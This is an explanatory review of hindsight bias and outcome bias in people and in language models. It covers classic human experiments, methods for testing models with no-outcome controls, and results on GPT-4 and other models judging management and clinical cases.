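# Hindsight and outcome bias measured in large language models

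## What hindsight bias and outcome bias are

Hindsight bias means judging an outcome to have been more likely or more foreseeable because one knows that it happened. Outcome bias means rating a decision as better or worse because of its result, even though the information available at the time was the same. Psychologists have studied both errors in people for decades, and more recently researchers have run similar tests on language models. Some of these models now work as judges, grading the output, reasoning or conduct of people or other models. A judge may well have information about how the thing it grades turned out.

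A surgeon operates on a man with a heart condition, knowing that 8% of patients die from the operation, and the man dies. A reviewer who later concludes that the risk must have been more like 30%, and that the surgeon should have foreseen the death, shows hindsight bias. A reviewer who accepts the 8% but still calls the decision to operate a bad one because the man died shows outcome bias. *Looking back on the London Olympics* (Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch, 2015) also uses a fatal operation to explain that hindsight bias distorts what the reviewer believes about the event, while outcome bias distorts how the reviewer evaluates the person who acted.

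An ex ante judgment avoids both biases because it uses only what people knew, or could have known, before the outcome. Roese and Vohs (2012) note that in many countries the law lets courts judge a defendant only on what he or she could reasonably have known at the time.

### Fischhoff's experiment

The classic experiment on hindsight dates from 1975, and a medical journal later reprinted it as Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. Students in Israel read a vignette, a written case of about 150 words. One vignette described the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The others described a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and two patients in psychotherapy. Each vignette had four possible outcomes. A "Before" group read only the vignette. Four "After" groups also read a sentence presenting one of the outcomes as what had really happened, a different one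 for each group, so three of the four groups received a false report. Everyone then estimated the probability of each outcome based on the passage, with the four estimates adding up to 100%.

The Before group gave a British victory a probability of 33.8% on average, while students who had read that the British won gave it 57.2%. False reports had a similar effect. The average probability of a Gurkha victory rose from 21.3% to 38.4% among students who were told, falsely, that the Gurkhas had won. Fischhoff made 24 comparisons of this kind, and in all of them students rated an outcome as more likely when they were told it had happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The proportional increase was largest for the least expected outcomes.

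Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed to matter. The vignette mentioned that the British officers had learned caution only after some sharp defeats. Students who believed the British had won rated this detail highly relevant, while students who believed the Gurkhas had won thought it rather irrelevant. Fischhoff's preferred explanation, which starts from this shift, is that readers fit the outcome into a coherent story as soon as they hear it and afterwards cannot recover their earlier state of mind.

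Fischhoff himself raised the objection that a reader may legitimately learn from a report of what happened. Someone who knows of four such wars, two of them Gurkha victories, and then hears of another Gurkha victory can properly put the chance of one above 50%. Two further experiments largely answer this objection. In one, students had to answer as they would have if they had not known the outcome. In the other, they had to guess the answers of students who did not know it. Anything they learned about wars from the outcome should not affect their answers to either question, since the right answer is whatever uninformed students actually say. Yet the probability given to the reported outcome still rose by 9.2 points in the first experiment and 8.7 in the second, and neither figure differed significantly from the original 10.8.

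FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat this work and two failures. The success, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, had 890 participants and an average effect of d = 0.60, where d is the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation. *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the failures, which repeated the "answer as if you did not know" experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference between hindsight and foresight, with a pooled effect of d = 0.12.

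*Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff's retrospective, reports the bias in a wide range of laboratory and real-world settings beyond these vignettes. Researchers in other fields have connected it with problems in medical diagnosis, patent evaluation and safety engineering. But its size clearly depends on the material and the participants, so the 10.8-point figure is a poor basis for judging people or models that answered different questions.

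### Memory, foreseeability and inevitability

Fischhoff's students estimated probabilities. Other experimenters ask people to recall an earlier forecast or to say whether they saw the outcome coming. Psychologists long treated all three as measures of the same thing, but Blank, Nestler and colleagues (2008) argued in *How many hindsight biases are there?* that they measure three separable components that are only partly dependent on each other.

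The memory component is about how people recall their own forecasts. An experimenter asks participants how many letters the Arabic alphabet has, reveals that the answer is 28, and then asks them to recall their first guess. Someone who guessed 40 but remembers guessing 34, which is closer to 28, shows the bias. Foreseeability is about whether people believe they knew the outcome would happen, and inevitability is about whether they believe the situation meant it had to happen. Probability estimates like those of Fischhoff's students count as a measure of inevitability.

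*Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* (Groß and Bayen, 2021) measured all three components in the same people, 46 younger adults (average age 22) and 45 older adults (average age 73). Participants listened to 16 everyday scenarios, such as a visit to the dentist, with the ending left off. On scales from 0 to 100, they rated how well they expected each situation to turn out, how foreseeable the outcome was, and how inevitable it was. Ten to fifteen minutes later, they heard each scenario again with a good or bad ending, repeated the last two ratings, and tried to recall what they had first expected.

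Participants showed the usual bias in memory, as their recalled expectations moved 7.2 points towards the ending they had heard. The other two components, foreseeability and inevitability, went the opposite way, with ratings falling by 12.6 and 8.5 points respectively. The endings therefore seemed less predictable in hindsight than before, especially the bad ones. Age made a difference only to memory, where the older adults showed the stronger bias.

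Reversals like this have plausible explanations. Groß and Bayen point out that their scenarios gave no reason for the outcome, and people need a causal story to feel that something was bound to happen. Their participants had also expected things to go well, so a bad ending surprised them. Whatever the right explanation, a finding about one component does not carry over to the others, and a single figure for "hindsight bias" usually measures only one of them.

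### Baron and Hershey's experiment and its replication

A reviewer may condemn the surgeon because of hindsight bias, since the death makes the risk look larger and the decision therefore looks worse. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) stated the risk in every case to test whether the outcome also affects judgments of a decision without changing the estimate of risk.

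Twenty students at the University of Pennsylvania rated 15 medical decisions. In one case, a 55-year-old man had chest pain that kept him from working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to go ahead. The operation succeeded in one version of the case and the man died in another, and the students saw the two versions at different points in the series. They rated the decision on a scale from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite decision would be inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). The instructions reminded them to evaluate the quality of the thinking behind the decision.

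Baron and Hershey's measure is the one that matters most for the experiments on models. It is the outcome effect:

outcome effect = mean rating after a good result − mean rating of the same decision after a bad result

For the physician's decision, the two mean ratings were 0.85 and −0.05, an outcome effect of 0.90. Across all seven matched pairs of cases, the effect was 0.70. That probably understates the effect, because every student saw both versions and many said they remembered their earlier rating and repeated it. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether the outcome should count. Seven said no and one was unsure, but those seven still showed a significant outcome effect.

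Readers of medical cases may suspect that the physician knew something they did not, so Baron and Hershey then tested gambles settled by a fair roulette wheel. The outcome still affected participants' ratings. Participants even rated a person who had turned down a gamble more highly when the gamble would have lost.

Their last experiment is the neatest because the better decision went with the worse result. Readers imagined another student choosing for them both between an ordinary deck of cards and a "mystery" deck with an unknown share of red cards. A red card won $20. In one condition, the student drew first from the mystery deck and then from the ordinary deck. Switching was right after a black card but a slight mistake after a red one, which was a reason to stay with the mystery deck. Readers nonetheless trusted the winner more. Thirteen became more willing to let the winner choose for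 them again and one became less willing, while for the loser three became more willing and twelve less willing.

Baron and Hershey suspected that outcome bias comes from overusing a sensible rule of thumb. Bad results often do come from bad decisions, but people also apply the rule where it doesn't fit. A death during surgery also draws attention to the arguments against operating, though ratings of those arguments explained only part of the effect. A few participants also seemed to regard luck as a personal trait that some physicians have more of than others.

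Twenty students is a small sample. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) preregistered their hypotheses and analyses and repeated the bypass case online with 692 participants. They used a between-participants design, in which each person read only one version and so had no earlier rating to copy.

| Who decided | Study | Mean after success | Mean after failure | Outcome effect | d |
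|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | Baron and Hershey | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Physician | Aiyer and colleagues | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.36 | 1.10 |
| Patient | Baron and Hershey | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Patient | Aiyer and colleagues | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.77 |

The effect is larger throughout, but Aiyer and colleagues warn against comparing values of d across the two designs, and they tested only one scenario, while the original study tested several. Neither they nor Baron and Hershey included a group that rated the decision without learning the result, so neither experiment can show whether success raises the rating, failure lowers it, or both. A study of a language model can easily add this no-outcome control by asking the same question in a fresh session that doesn't include the outcome.

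In the replication, Aiyer and colleagues asked all participants whether the outcome should count in evaluating the decision, and only 44 answered that it should not. The average answer in every condition was above 4 on a scale where 5 meant "definitely yes". The outcome still affected the ratings of those 44 (d = 0.64, with a confidence interval from 0.21 to 1.08), which supports the claim that people show outcome bias against their own principles. But most participants rated by the result and, when asked, approved of doing so. They may have been justifying the rating they had just given, since the question about principle always came second.

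It is still unclear how much of this is due to hindsight bias in ordinary life, where nobody states the odds. Two weeks after the 2012 Olympics, Blank and colleagues asked people in Britain and Germany how well the Games had gone, how foreseeable that had been, and how good the decision to award them to London was. Perceived success and foreseeability each predicted how people rated the decision, but success was the stronger predictor. The study found no sign that success influenced the ratings through foreseeability. The data are correlational, and Blank and colleagues expect the role of hindsight bias to vary from case to case.

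### When an outcome is fair evidence

None of this means that a reviewer should always ignore results. Suppose that 70% of the agents doing some job are careful and fail 5% of the time, while 30% are careless and fail 20% of the time. A reviewer knows these figures but cannot tell which kind of agent did the work, and the work has failed. Among 1,000 agents, the 700 careful ones produce 35 failures and the 300 careless ones produce 60. Bayes' rule gives the chance that this agent was careful:

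P(careful | failure) = (0.70 × 0.05) / (0.70 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.20) = 0.035 / 0.095 ≈ 0.37

A single failure has correctly lowered the probability that the agent was careful from 70% to about 37%. A success would have raised it only to about 73%. A reviewer who scored agents by this probability would show an outcome effect of almost 37 points without making any mistake.

If the reviewer instead has the full record of what the agent knew and did, and the record shows that the agent was careful, then a failure is one of the 5% that careful agents have anyway. The probability that the agent was careful is 100% whether the work failed or succeeded. The correct outcome effect is therefore zero, because the outcome adds nothing to the assessment of the decision.

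Baron and Hershey use the term Actor Information for facts that only the decision maker had. An outcome is legitimate evidence about those facts, so after a space-shuttle accident, someone with nothing else to go on can reasonably suspect that the decision was made badly. An experiment on outcome bias has to leave no Actor Information, which is why the vignettes state the odds and tell readers that the physician knew nothing more. Readers may doubt this, but Baron and Hershey reply that doubting the description without good reason is itself a bias. Outcomes can also provide information for later choices, as a red card from the mystery deck does, but that doesn't make the earlier choice a worse one.

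Researchers have disputed whether published experiments meet this condition. Hershey and Baron complained in 1992 that research on judgment by outcomes had often failed to establish that such judgment was a bias. Lipshitz replied in *Judgment by Outcomes* (1995) that one can study how people judge by outcomes without settling that question. An outcome effect is a difference between two averages, and it is outcome bias only if the reviewer had all the relevant information.

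The wording of the question also matters. Blank and colleagues observe that "decision" can mean the whole episode, including the result, or only the process of deciding. A diner who enjoyed the fish will say that ordering it was a good decision, and nobody would call that an error. A participant who uses the same wider sense to give a low mark to a surgeon whose patient died has answered a different question from the one the experimenter intended. Asking participants to rate the quality of thinking, as Baron and Hershey did, guards against this better than just asking them to evaluate the decision.

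The same difficulty arises when language models make the decisions. In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, Helzner (2026) had two models choose among insurance claims and gambles. Helzner measured how closely their choices followed expected utility, the sum of the values of the possible results, each weighted by its probability, rather than scoring the choices by their results. This measure does not depend on which result occurs. Helzner argues that results measure the quality of decisions only under strong assumptions, for example that the decision maker has the right incentives and enough information to learn the true probabilities.

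## How the tests are run on models, and what a known answer does to their estimates

Experiments on language models follow much the same plan as Baron and Hershey's. The researcher writes several versions of a case that differ only in the outcome. For example, a port manager keeps a crane working although the forecast gives a 10% chance of dangerous gusts. In one version, the afternoon stays calm and the ship is unloaded on time. In another, a gust topples the crane. A third version stops at the manager's decision and serves as the no-outcome control. The researcher presents each version in a new conversation that contains nothing from earlier ones and asks the model to rate the decision from −3 to 3. The researcher repeats each question many times, does the same with other cases, and compares the averages.

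Suppose the mean rating is 1.6 after the calm afternoon, 0.8 after the accident and 1.4 in the control, where the case stops at the decision. The outcome effect is 1.6 − 0.8 = 0.8. Relative to the control, the accident lowered the rating by 0.6, while the calm afternoon raised it by only 0.2.

In a test for hindsight bias, the researcher has to describe the weather without giving odds. If the text gives the chance of gusts as 10%, a model can copy that number when asked for a probability. The question must also be about the probability before the outcome, since the correct probability of an accident that has already happened is 100%. A test for outcome bias should include the odds, as Baron and Hershey's cases did.

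### What a fresh session makes possible

Experimenters who study people must choose between two imperfect designs. They can question the same person before and after revealing the outcome, but the first answer may influence the second, as it did for Baron and Hershey's students. Or they can question separate groups, which shows the average difference but not what any one informed person would have said without the information.

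Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, combined the two designs by having each participant give three successive judgments about two scenarios, and found the bias both within and between participants. When they reversed the usual order and gave the hindsight instructions before the foresight instructions, the probabilities came down again. People can evidently undo some of the effect of an outcome when asked to, but researchers can't remove their knowledge of it to check how close their adjusted estimates are to the ones they would have given without it.

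A researcher can give the same model every version of a case, each in a separate session that contains nothing from the others. Each case has its own control, so the researcher can calculate an outcome effect for a single vignette and model, and then look at which kinds of case produce a large effect.

Tests on models reveal little about the memory component of hindsight bias, which studies of people can measure. A model in a fresh session has no earlier forecast to misremember, and if the forecast is still in the session, the model can copy it exactly. The tests mostly measure the other two components, inevitability and foreseeability, which went the opposite way from memory in Groß and Bayen's experiment.

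Even a new session can expose the model to the outcome, because a chat service may carry over notes from earlier conversations or find the outcome by searching the web. Jia (2026) points out in *HindsightBench* that several services released in 2026 turn on retrieval or other tools by default. Researchers therefore have to switch these tools off and record that they did.

### Outcomes the model already knows

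Fischhoff's vignette about the war between the British and the Gurkhas would make a poor test for a language model, because the outcome is very probably in the training data. Suppose a model gives a British victory 85% without being told the result and 87% after being told. The control session would already reflect the outcome from training, so the two-point difference would not show that the model is nearly immune to hindsight bias.

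Famous vignettes are unreliable tests even when their events are fictional. Textbooks and articles describe the bypass operation and teach that its result should not matter. A model trained on them may give the taught answer to that case but still show the bias in a less familiar one, such as a case about a crane. It might also reproduce the result published for human participants. New cases with invented people and events are safer, but a well-known plot may still be recognisable if only the names are changed.

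A model can thus get an outcome from the prompt or from its training. If the outcome is in the prompt, the researcher can delete it and ask again. An outcome learned in training is stored in the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and starting a new session does not remove it.

Jia's experiment shows that a small cue can bring out this stored knowledge. Jia gave 15 models US economic data for single months between 2005 and 2026, in the form available at the time, and each model wrote eight market hypotheses per month. Jia then measured how much more often the hypotheses were bearish, meaning that they predicted a fall, in 11 crisis months such as October 2008 than in 36 calm ones. One version of the prompt contained neither the date nor any clues to it, and another added back only the date.

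The date alone widened the gap in pessimism between crisis and calm months in all six models of the 2026 generation and in four of five from 2025. It had no significant effect in the three 2024 models for which Jia could measure it. When Jia attached false dates to the data, the models' pessimism tended to follow those dates. The effect was largest in Claude Haiku 4.5, where the gap was 49.5 percentage points wider when Jia sorted the answers by the false dates than by the true ones. These models were recalling what a period was like, but not necessarily what the market did in a given month. Either kind of knowledge would spoil a no-outcome control.

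Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing events that happened after the model's training data end, but they must find that date for each model. Jia estimated it from the last month for which a model still reported market outcomes when given only the date. The estimates for 12 models ran from December 2023 to October 2025. When the company had published its own date, Jia's estimate was usually earlier, by up to eight months. For five models, the estimated date fell inside the period that a researcher would have treated as unknown to every model if they had used the same calendar window for all of them.

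### Repeated answers from one model

The value of d depends on both the size of the effect and the standard deviation. Among people, the standard deviation mostly reflects differences between individuals. Aiyer and colleagues' results for the physician imply a standard deviation of about 1.24 on the seven-point scale.

Repeated answers from one model have no such source of variety. They differ because the software picks each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At a temperature of 0 the model takes the likeliest continuation every time, and repeated answers to one prompt are nearly identical. The effect on d can be dramatic:

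| Outcome effect | Standard deviation | d |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.53 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 2.0 |

Both groups moved their ratings by 0.8 points, but comparing only the values of d would make the group in the second row look almost four times as biased as the group in the first. The difference in points on a common scale, reported with the standard deviations, is a better way to compare models and people.

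Answers can be uniform even at higher temperatures. Jia asked each model up to 20 times what the market had done in a given month, at a temperature of 1.0, and some models reported an outcome practically every time for every month in the analysis. The recall rate varied so little that a regression using it broke down and returned a coefficient of 12.5. Jia then added a rule that leaves the coefficient undefined when the rate varies too little. A standardised effect has the same weakness, because it also divides by a quantity that may be close to zero.

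A large number of answers can also mislead when they come from only a few models. Grander, Mosub and Kordova (2026), in *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models*, analysed 507 human answers and 1,521 model answers to tasks on two other biases, the availability heuristic and confirmation bias. All the model answers came from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. More answers from these three would show more precisely how they respond to those prompts, but not how other models would respond.

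The same goes for personas. A researcher may open the prompt by telling the model it is a retired nurse of 68 or a young lawyer in Ohio, and then count every persona as a participant. But a hundred personas are a hundred different prompts to one model. They can show whether the result holds when the wording changes, but a statistical test that treats them as a hundred independent participants will overstate the certainty of the result.

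The precision of an estimated outcome effect usually depends most on the number of different cases. Suppose a researcher runs 500 sessions for each version of one case, and the responses have a standard deviation of 0.4. The standard error of the outcome effect for that case is 0.4 × √(2/500) ≈ 0.025. If the true effect varies between cases with a standard deviation of 0.6, and the researcher has ten cases, the standard error of the average effect is at least 0.6/√10 ≈ 0.19, more than seven times as large. Reducing it below 0.19 requires more cases, not more sessions per case.

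Many studies also lack a human comparison group. Grander and colleagues list 15 earlier studies of cognitive biases in models and mark only two as having a human baseline. Ten relied on established findings, which usually came from different participants, with different wording and sometimes a different scale. Such studies can show that a model has a bias, but they are weak evidence that the bias is larger or smaller than in people.

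### Option order, answer format and the copy of the model

Language models tend to favour answers in certain positions in a list. If a model favours the first option in both versions of a case, part of that preference cancels out when the researcher subtracts one rating from the other. But a strong preference can make the model choose the same option both times, which hides a real effect. To counter this, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) reversed the order of the options in a randomly chosen half of their tests in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*.

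The software that reads the answers can also change the result. Jia's first version rejected answers with a misplaced comma. A more tolerant version, run on the same text, recovered 100 answers from one model and moved the estimated effect of the date by 5.8 percentage points.

A model's name doesn't fully identify what a researcher has tested. Companies often store a model's weights with fewer digits to save memory, which engineers call quantization. Jia ran Qwen3.6-27B at three levels of precision. The date widened the gap between crisis and calm months by 19.3 points in the 8-bit version and 17.2 points in a 4-bit version, but by only 5.6 points in the 16-bit version, where the confidence interval included zero. The 16-bit result fell outside the limit on acceptable differences that Jia had set beforehand. An outcome effect could be just as sensitive to precision, so a report should name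 the exact version and settings.

### A hindsight test on 20 models

The largest set of results on hindsight bias in models comes from Malberg and colleagues, who tested 20 models for 30 biases in 2024. They had GPT-4o write 200 management scenarios, covering eight kinds of manager in each of 25 industry groups. In one, a clinical operations manager at a drug company decides whether to go ahead with Phase 3 trials. GPT-4o then filled in the details of five tests per scenario for each bias, for a total of 1,000 tests of hindsight bias and 30,000 tests across all biases. Malberg and colleagues checked 300 of the tests by hand and found flaws in three.

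Each hindsight test describes a quantity and reports, in words, what a group of independent evaluators thought of it. The model estimates the percentage the evaluators gave, choosing from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. A second version adds the true value and states that the evaluators did not know it. The model received the two versions in independent calls at a temperature of 0. It could reason freely before choosing, and another prompt then extracted its choice.

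The design resembles the experiment in which Fischhoff's students guessed the answers of others who had not heard the outcome. If the model's answer moves towards the true value, Malberg and colleagues count the movement as hindsight bias. Their scoring formula, in the form that fits this test, is:

score = (|a₁ − y| − |a₂ − y|) / max(|a₁ − y|, |a₂ − y|)

Here a₁ is the model's answer without the true value and a₂ is its answer with it. The general formula allows a different reference point y for each kind of test, and the description of the hindsight test implies that y is the true value. Suppose the true value is 80 and the model answers 50 without seeing it and 70 after seeing it. The distance from the true value shrinks from 30 to 10, so the score is (30 − 10)/30 ≈ 0.67. A score of 0 means the distance did not change, and a negative score means it grew.

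The division puts every test on a scale from −1 to 1, but it also separates the score from the size of the shift:

| True value | Answer without it | Answer with it | Shift in points | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 50 | 70 | 20 | 0.67 |
| 80 | 70 | 80 | 10 | 1.00 |
| 80 | 10 | 40 | 30 | 0.43 |
| 80 | 70 | 90 | 20 | 0.00 |

A model that starts one step from the truth, where a step is the smallest change the scale allows, can get the maximum score by moving that one step. A model that starts far from the truth and moves three steps gets less than half that score. An average score therefore cannot be converted into percentage points or compared with Fischhoff's 10.8.

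All 20 models had positive average scores, from 0.12 for Llama 3.2 1B to 0.53 for Gemini 1.5 Flash. A program that chose options at random scored 0.01. The published average of 0.33 appears to include the random program, since the 20 models alone average about 0.345. The low score of Llama 3.2 1B is weak evidence of good judgment, because this very small model failed to choose any option in a third of its tests across all the biases.

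Larger models were less biased than smaller ones in some families and more biased in others. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.17, far below the smaller Flash, and GPT-4o scored 0.34 against 0.44 for GPT-4o mini. But Mistral Large scored 0.47 against 0.29 for Mistral Small, and the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 scored 0.45 against 0.22 for the 9-billion-parameter version.

These results make it fairly clear that the true value pulled the models' answers towards it. It is harder to say how much of the pull was an error, because the true value is also evidence about what competent evaluators would have estimated. Suppose the evaluators called demand "fairly high", which could equally well mean 60% or 80%, so the best guess of their estimate is 70%. The model is then given the true figure, 80%. If evaluators in that situation say 80% three times as often as 60%, the best guess rises to 0.75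 × 80 + 0.25 × 60 = 75%. On a scale that allowed this answer, the shift from 70% to 75% would score 0.5 without any bias.

Fischhoff could check his students' guesses against the answers of a real uninformed group. The evaluators in the management scenarios are fictional, so there is no real estimate to compare with the model's guess. A better test would take real forecasts by people or models, show the model the evidence those forecasters had, and measure how much less accurately it guessed their forecasts when it knew the outcome.

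The models are also all from 2024 or earlier, so their scores don't show how current models would do on the same test.

### Hindsight in clinical records

Newer research on hindsight has concentrated on medicine, where a model may see a patient's whole record and then have to judge what was likely on the day of admission. Researchers can seldom remove the outcome from such a record by deleting one sentence, because doctors write discharge summaries after they know the diagnosis, and the diagnosis influences which symptoms they mention and what they call them.

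Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, measured how much of the answer such texts reveal. They prepared several descriptions of each patient from emergency admissions in MIMIC-IV, a large database of hospital records. Four models (Phi-4 and three sizes of Qwen2.5) picked the diagnosis from 50 groups. The table shows the average share of correct answers for the same 1,053 patients.

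| What the model read | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Sex and main complaint | 25.2% |
| Triage record and earlier medical history | 25.4% |
| Model-written summary based on later records, screened for the diagnosis | 39.7% |
| History from the discharge summary | 45.3% |

Removing the names of diagnoses from every text lowered the scores, but the 14-point gap between the summary and the triage version remained. The summary's smoother style did not account for the gap either, since rewriting the triage version as a narrative raised accuracy by only 1.5 points. Zhu and colleagues repeated the test on 1,091 other patients, using criteria they had fixed beforehand, and found a gap of 11.1 points. Part of the gap seems to come from words that hint at the diagnosis, such as "melena", the medical word for black stools, which points to bleeding in the gut without naming it.

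Some of the extra detail may be legitimate. The database has no notes from the doctor who first examined the patient, so the triage version leaves out things the patient could have said on arrival. Zhu and colleagues therefore treat the gap as an upper limit on the effect of hindsight. The models were also small and fairly old. But the finding raises serious doubts about no-outcome controls made by cutting the last line from a finished record. Such a control may still contain the outcome, which would make the measured outcome effect too small.

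The explicit diagnosis made little difference in another part of the study. Some benchmarks use a second model to invent results for laboratory tests that nobody carried out. This model usually receives the final diagnosis, and critics worry that it will invent results to fit. Zhu and colleagues ran five such simulators with and without the diagnosis, and it changed how strongly the invented results pointed to the right answer by at most 1.4 percentage points. This is only limited reassurance, because the simulators had the discharge history in both conditions, and a simple text classifier identified the right diagnosis group from that history alone 55.9% of the time.

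A model shows hindsight bias when it has to judge an earlier moment and uses what became known later. None of the above is hindsight bias in the model that reads the text, because a model that gives a better diagnosis from better clues has made no error. *Hindsight bias in clinical temporal reasoning* (Matsuura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) examines how exposure to future data affects a model's judgment. *From Hindsight to Foresight* (Ling, 2026) cites that paper and Fischhoff's experiment as evidence that access to later information can alter judgments.

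Researchers can also look for the error in individual answers. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) labels a decision "hindsight reliance" if it explicitly relies on evidence not yet available at the time. It separates this from fabrication, where the model asserts a fact that the record lacks or contradicts. The label identifies a particular mistake, which a difference between two averages cannot do, but it only catches reliance that the model states. It would miss a model that raises a probability from 20% to 40% because it has seen the later scan, without mentioning the scan.

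Ling used "hindsight" in yet another sense. In the main experiment, on 181 cases, a model saw how a patient first presented and then asked for one piece of information at a time. After three requests, it named the right diagnosis in 33.1% of cases. In the hindsight condition, the model saw all the evidence in the completed case, but not the diagnosis, and ranked the most useful facts. A fresh call that received only the top three facts named the right diagnosis in 73.5% of cases.

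Part of the difference arose because many requests produced nothing new, so three requests yielded only about two facts on average. When Ling cut the hindsight list to the same number of facts, the shorter list still led to the right diagnosis in 63.0% of cases. Ling kept only cases that the model had diagnosed correctly with the full evidence, which favoured hindsight. Even so, the model was much better at recognising the decisive facts in a finished case than at asking for them beforehand. A reviewer with the same weakness could easily fault a doctor for not ordering a test that the reviewer would not have ordered either.

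## How a good or bad result changes a model's rating of the decision

In *Cognitive Biases and Artificial Intelligence*, Wang and Redelmeier (2024) tested GPT-4 for outcome bias with two versions of an emergency department case. The patient received the same treatment in both versions but recovered in one and died in the other. GPT-4 rated the treatment inappropriate in 0% of its answers when the patient recovered and 85% when the patient died.

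Wang and Redelmeier also concluded that such models are generally more biased than practising clinicians. GPT-4 was almost certainly biased in this case, but the comparison with clinicians is much less certain.

### Ten biases and 500 synthetic clinicians

The emergency case was one of ten vignettes, each written to test a different bias. *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning* (Petrova, 2025), an article on the news site PsyPost, describes the method. Each vignette had two versions with the same clinical facts. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro answered both versions in free text as each of 500 invented clinicians, who differed in specialty, years of experience, gender and location.

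GPT-4 showed a strong bias in nine of the ten vignettes. The table gives its results for three of those and for the exception.

| Difference between the versions | Answers counted | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer surgery described by survival or by mortality | Recommended surgery | 75% | 12% |
| Case opens with coughing up blood or with chronic lung disease | Listed a blood clot in the lung as a possible diagnosis | 100% | 26% |
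| Patient died or recovered | Called the treatment inappropriate | 85% | 0% |
| Virus common or rare among the people screened | Corrected for false positives | 94% | 93% |

The last row is the exception. Clinicians often forget to consider how common a disease is when they interpret a positive test, but GPT-4 nearly always took it into account.

Gemini behaved differently from GPT-4. It showed no framing effect in the lung cancer case, and some of its biases were the opposite of people's. For example, in a vignette about giving in to pressure, Gemini was less likely to order a test when someone had asked for it. Because the two models differ this much, GPT-4's result for the emergency case is a poor guide to how Gemini or any other model would respond to it.

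Wang and Redelmeier call the effect in the emergency case hindsight bias, but their design measures outcome bias, because the model judged the treatment, not how likely the death had been. Other medical researchers use the label the same way in a survey where 93 clinicians reviewed cases in which the patient either recovered or died. The emergency medicine blog St Emlyn's reproduces the survey's abstract in its post *Hindsight bias in Emergency Medicine*.

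### How clinicians judge similar cases

The claim that models are more biased than clinicians is about the ten biases together. In the lung cancer case, Petrova reports that the wording moved GPT-4's recommendations by 63 percentage points and those of physicians in earlier research by 34. These figures don't measure how clinicians respond to a death in the emergency department.

Some of the most comparable human data come from Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*. They sent four emergency cases to 191 Dutch doctors, mostly emergency physicians. For each case, a doctor was randomly shown a good outcome, a bad outcome or no outcome, and rated the quality of care from 0 to 5. Plaum and colleagues also sorted the answers into adequate and inadequate, which makes them easier to compare with GPT-4's. The table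 shows how many doctors considered the care adequate.

| Case, with the intended quality of care | Good outcome | No outcome given | Bad outcome | Gap between good and bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain (good) | 88% | 84% | 44% | 44 points |
| Trauma (below average) | 43% | 31% | 9% | 34 points |
| Chest pain (poor) | 24% | 8% | 5% | 19 points |

In the fourth case, a headache with excellent care, the outcome made no significant difference.

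Expert human reviewers also show outcome bias. PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, summarises an experiment in which experienced anaesthetists reviewed pairs of cases that were identical except for the severity of the injury. They were about 30% more likely to judge the care substandard when the injury was severe and permanent.

GPT-4's gap of 85 points is almost twice the largest gap among the Dutch doctors. If the cases and scoring were comparable, this would be a clear example of amplification, in which a model shows the same bias as people but more strongly.

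### Why 85 points may exaggerate the difference

Sorting ratings into two categories can turn a modest shift in the average into a large gap. Suppose the average rating of a treatment is 0.3 points on the favourable side of the cut-off after a recovery and 0.3 points on the unfavourable side after a death, an outcome effect of 0.6 points. If the ratings follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.2, roughly what Aiyer and colleagues found among people, 40% of reviewers will call the treatment inappropriate after a recovery and 60% after a death, a gap of 20 percentage points. A model whose ratings vary less, with a standard deviation of 0.3, will call it inappropriate 16% of the time after a recovery and 84% after a death. The same 0.6-point shift then produces a gap of 68 percentage points.

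Forcing a yes-or-no verdict can produce a gap without any bias. In the earlier example of careful and careless agents, a reviewer who knew only the result correctly put the chance of carelessness at about 27% after a success and 63% after a failure. If that reviewer has to pick the more likely option, they will call every success "careful" and every failure "careless", which makes the gap 100 points. This could explain some of GPT-4's answers without bias, but only if the vignette left real doubt about the quality of the treatment.

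The choice of case affects the result as much as the scoring does. The Dutch doctors' gaps ranged from nothing measurable to 44 points across four cases. Only the headache case showed no effect, and a test using that case alone would have suggested that doctors ignore outcomes. The four cases came from *The presence of outcome bias in emergency physician retrospective judgments* (Gupta et al., 2011), an American study in which 587 emergency physicians rated six cases. The outcome shifted ratings by about one step on a five-step scale, for example from average to good, when the care was of middling quality, and by less when the care was plainly good or plainly bad. A single case in which the quality of care is debatable is therefore likely to show a larger effect than a broader set of cases would, in people and perhaps also in models.

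Using 500 personas does not compensate for testing only one vignette, especially since Wang and Redelmeier found that the personas' characteristics barely affected the biases. The p-value (below 0.001) makes chance an unlikely explanation for the gap between these two prompts, but it is little evidence of how GPT-4 would rate other treatments.

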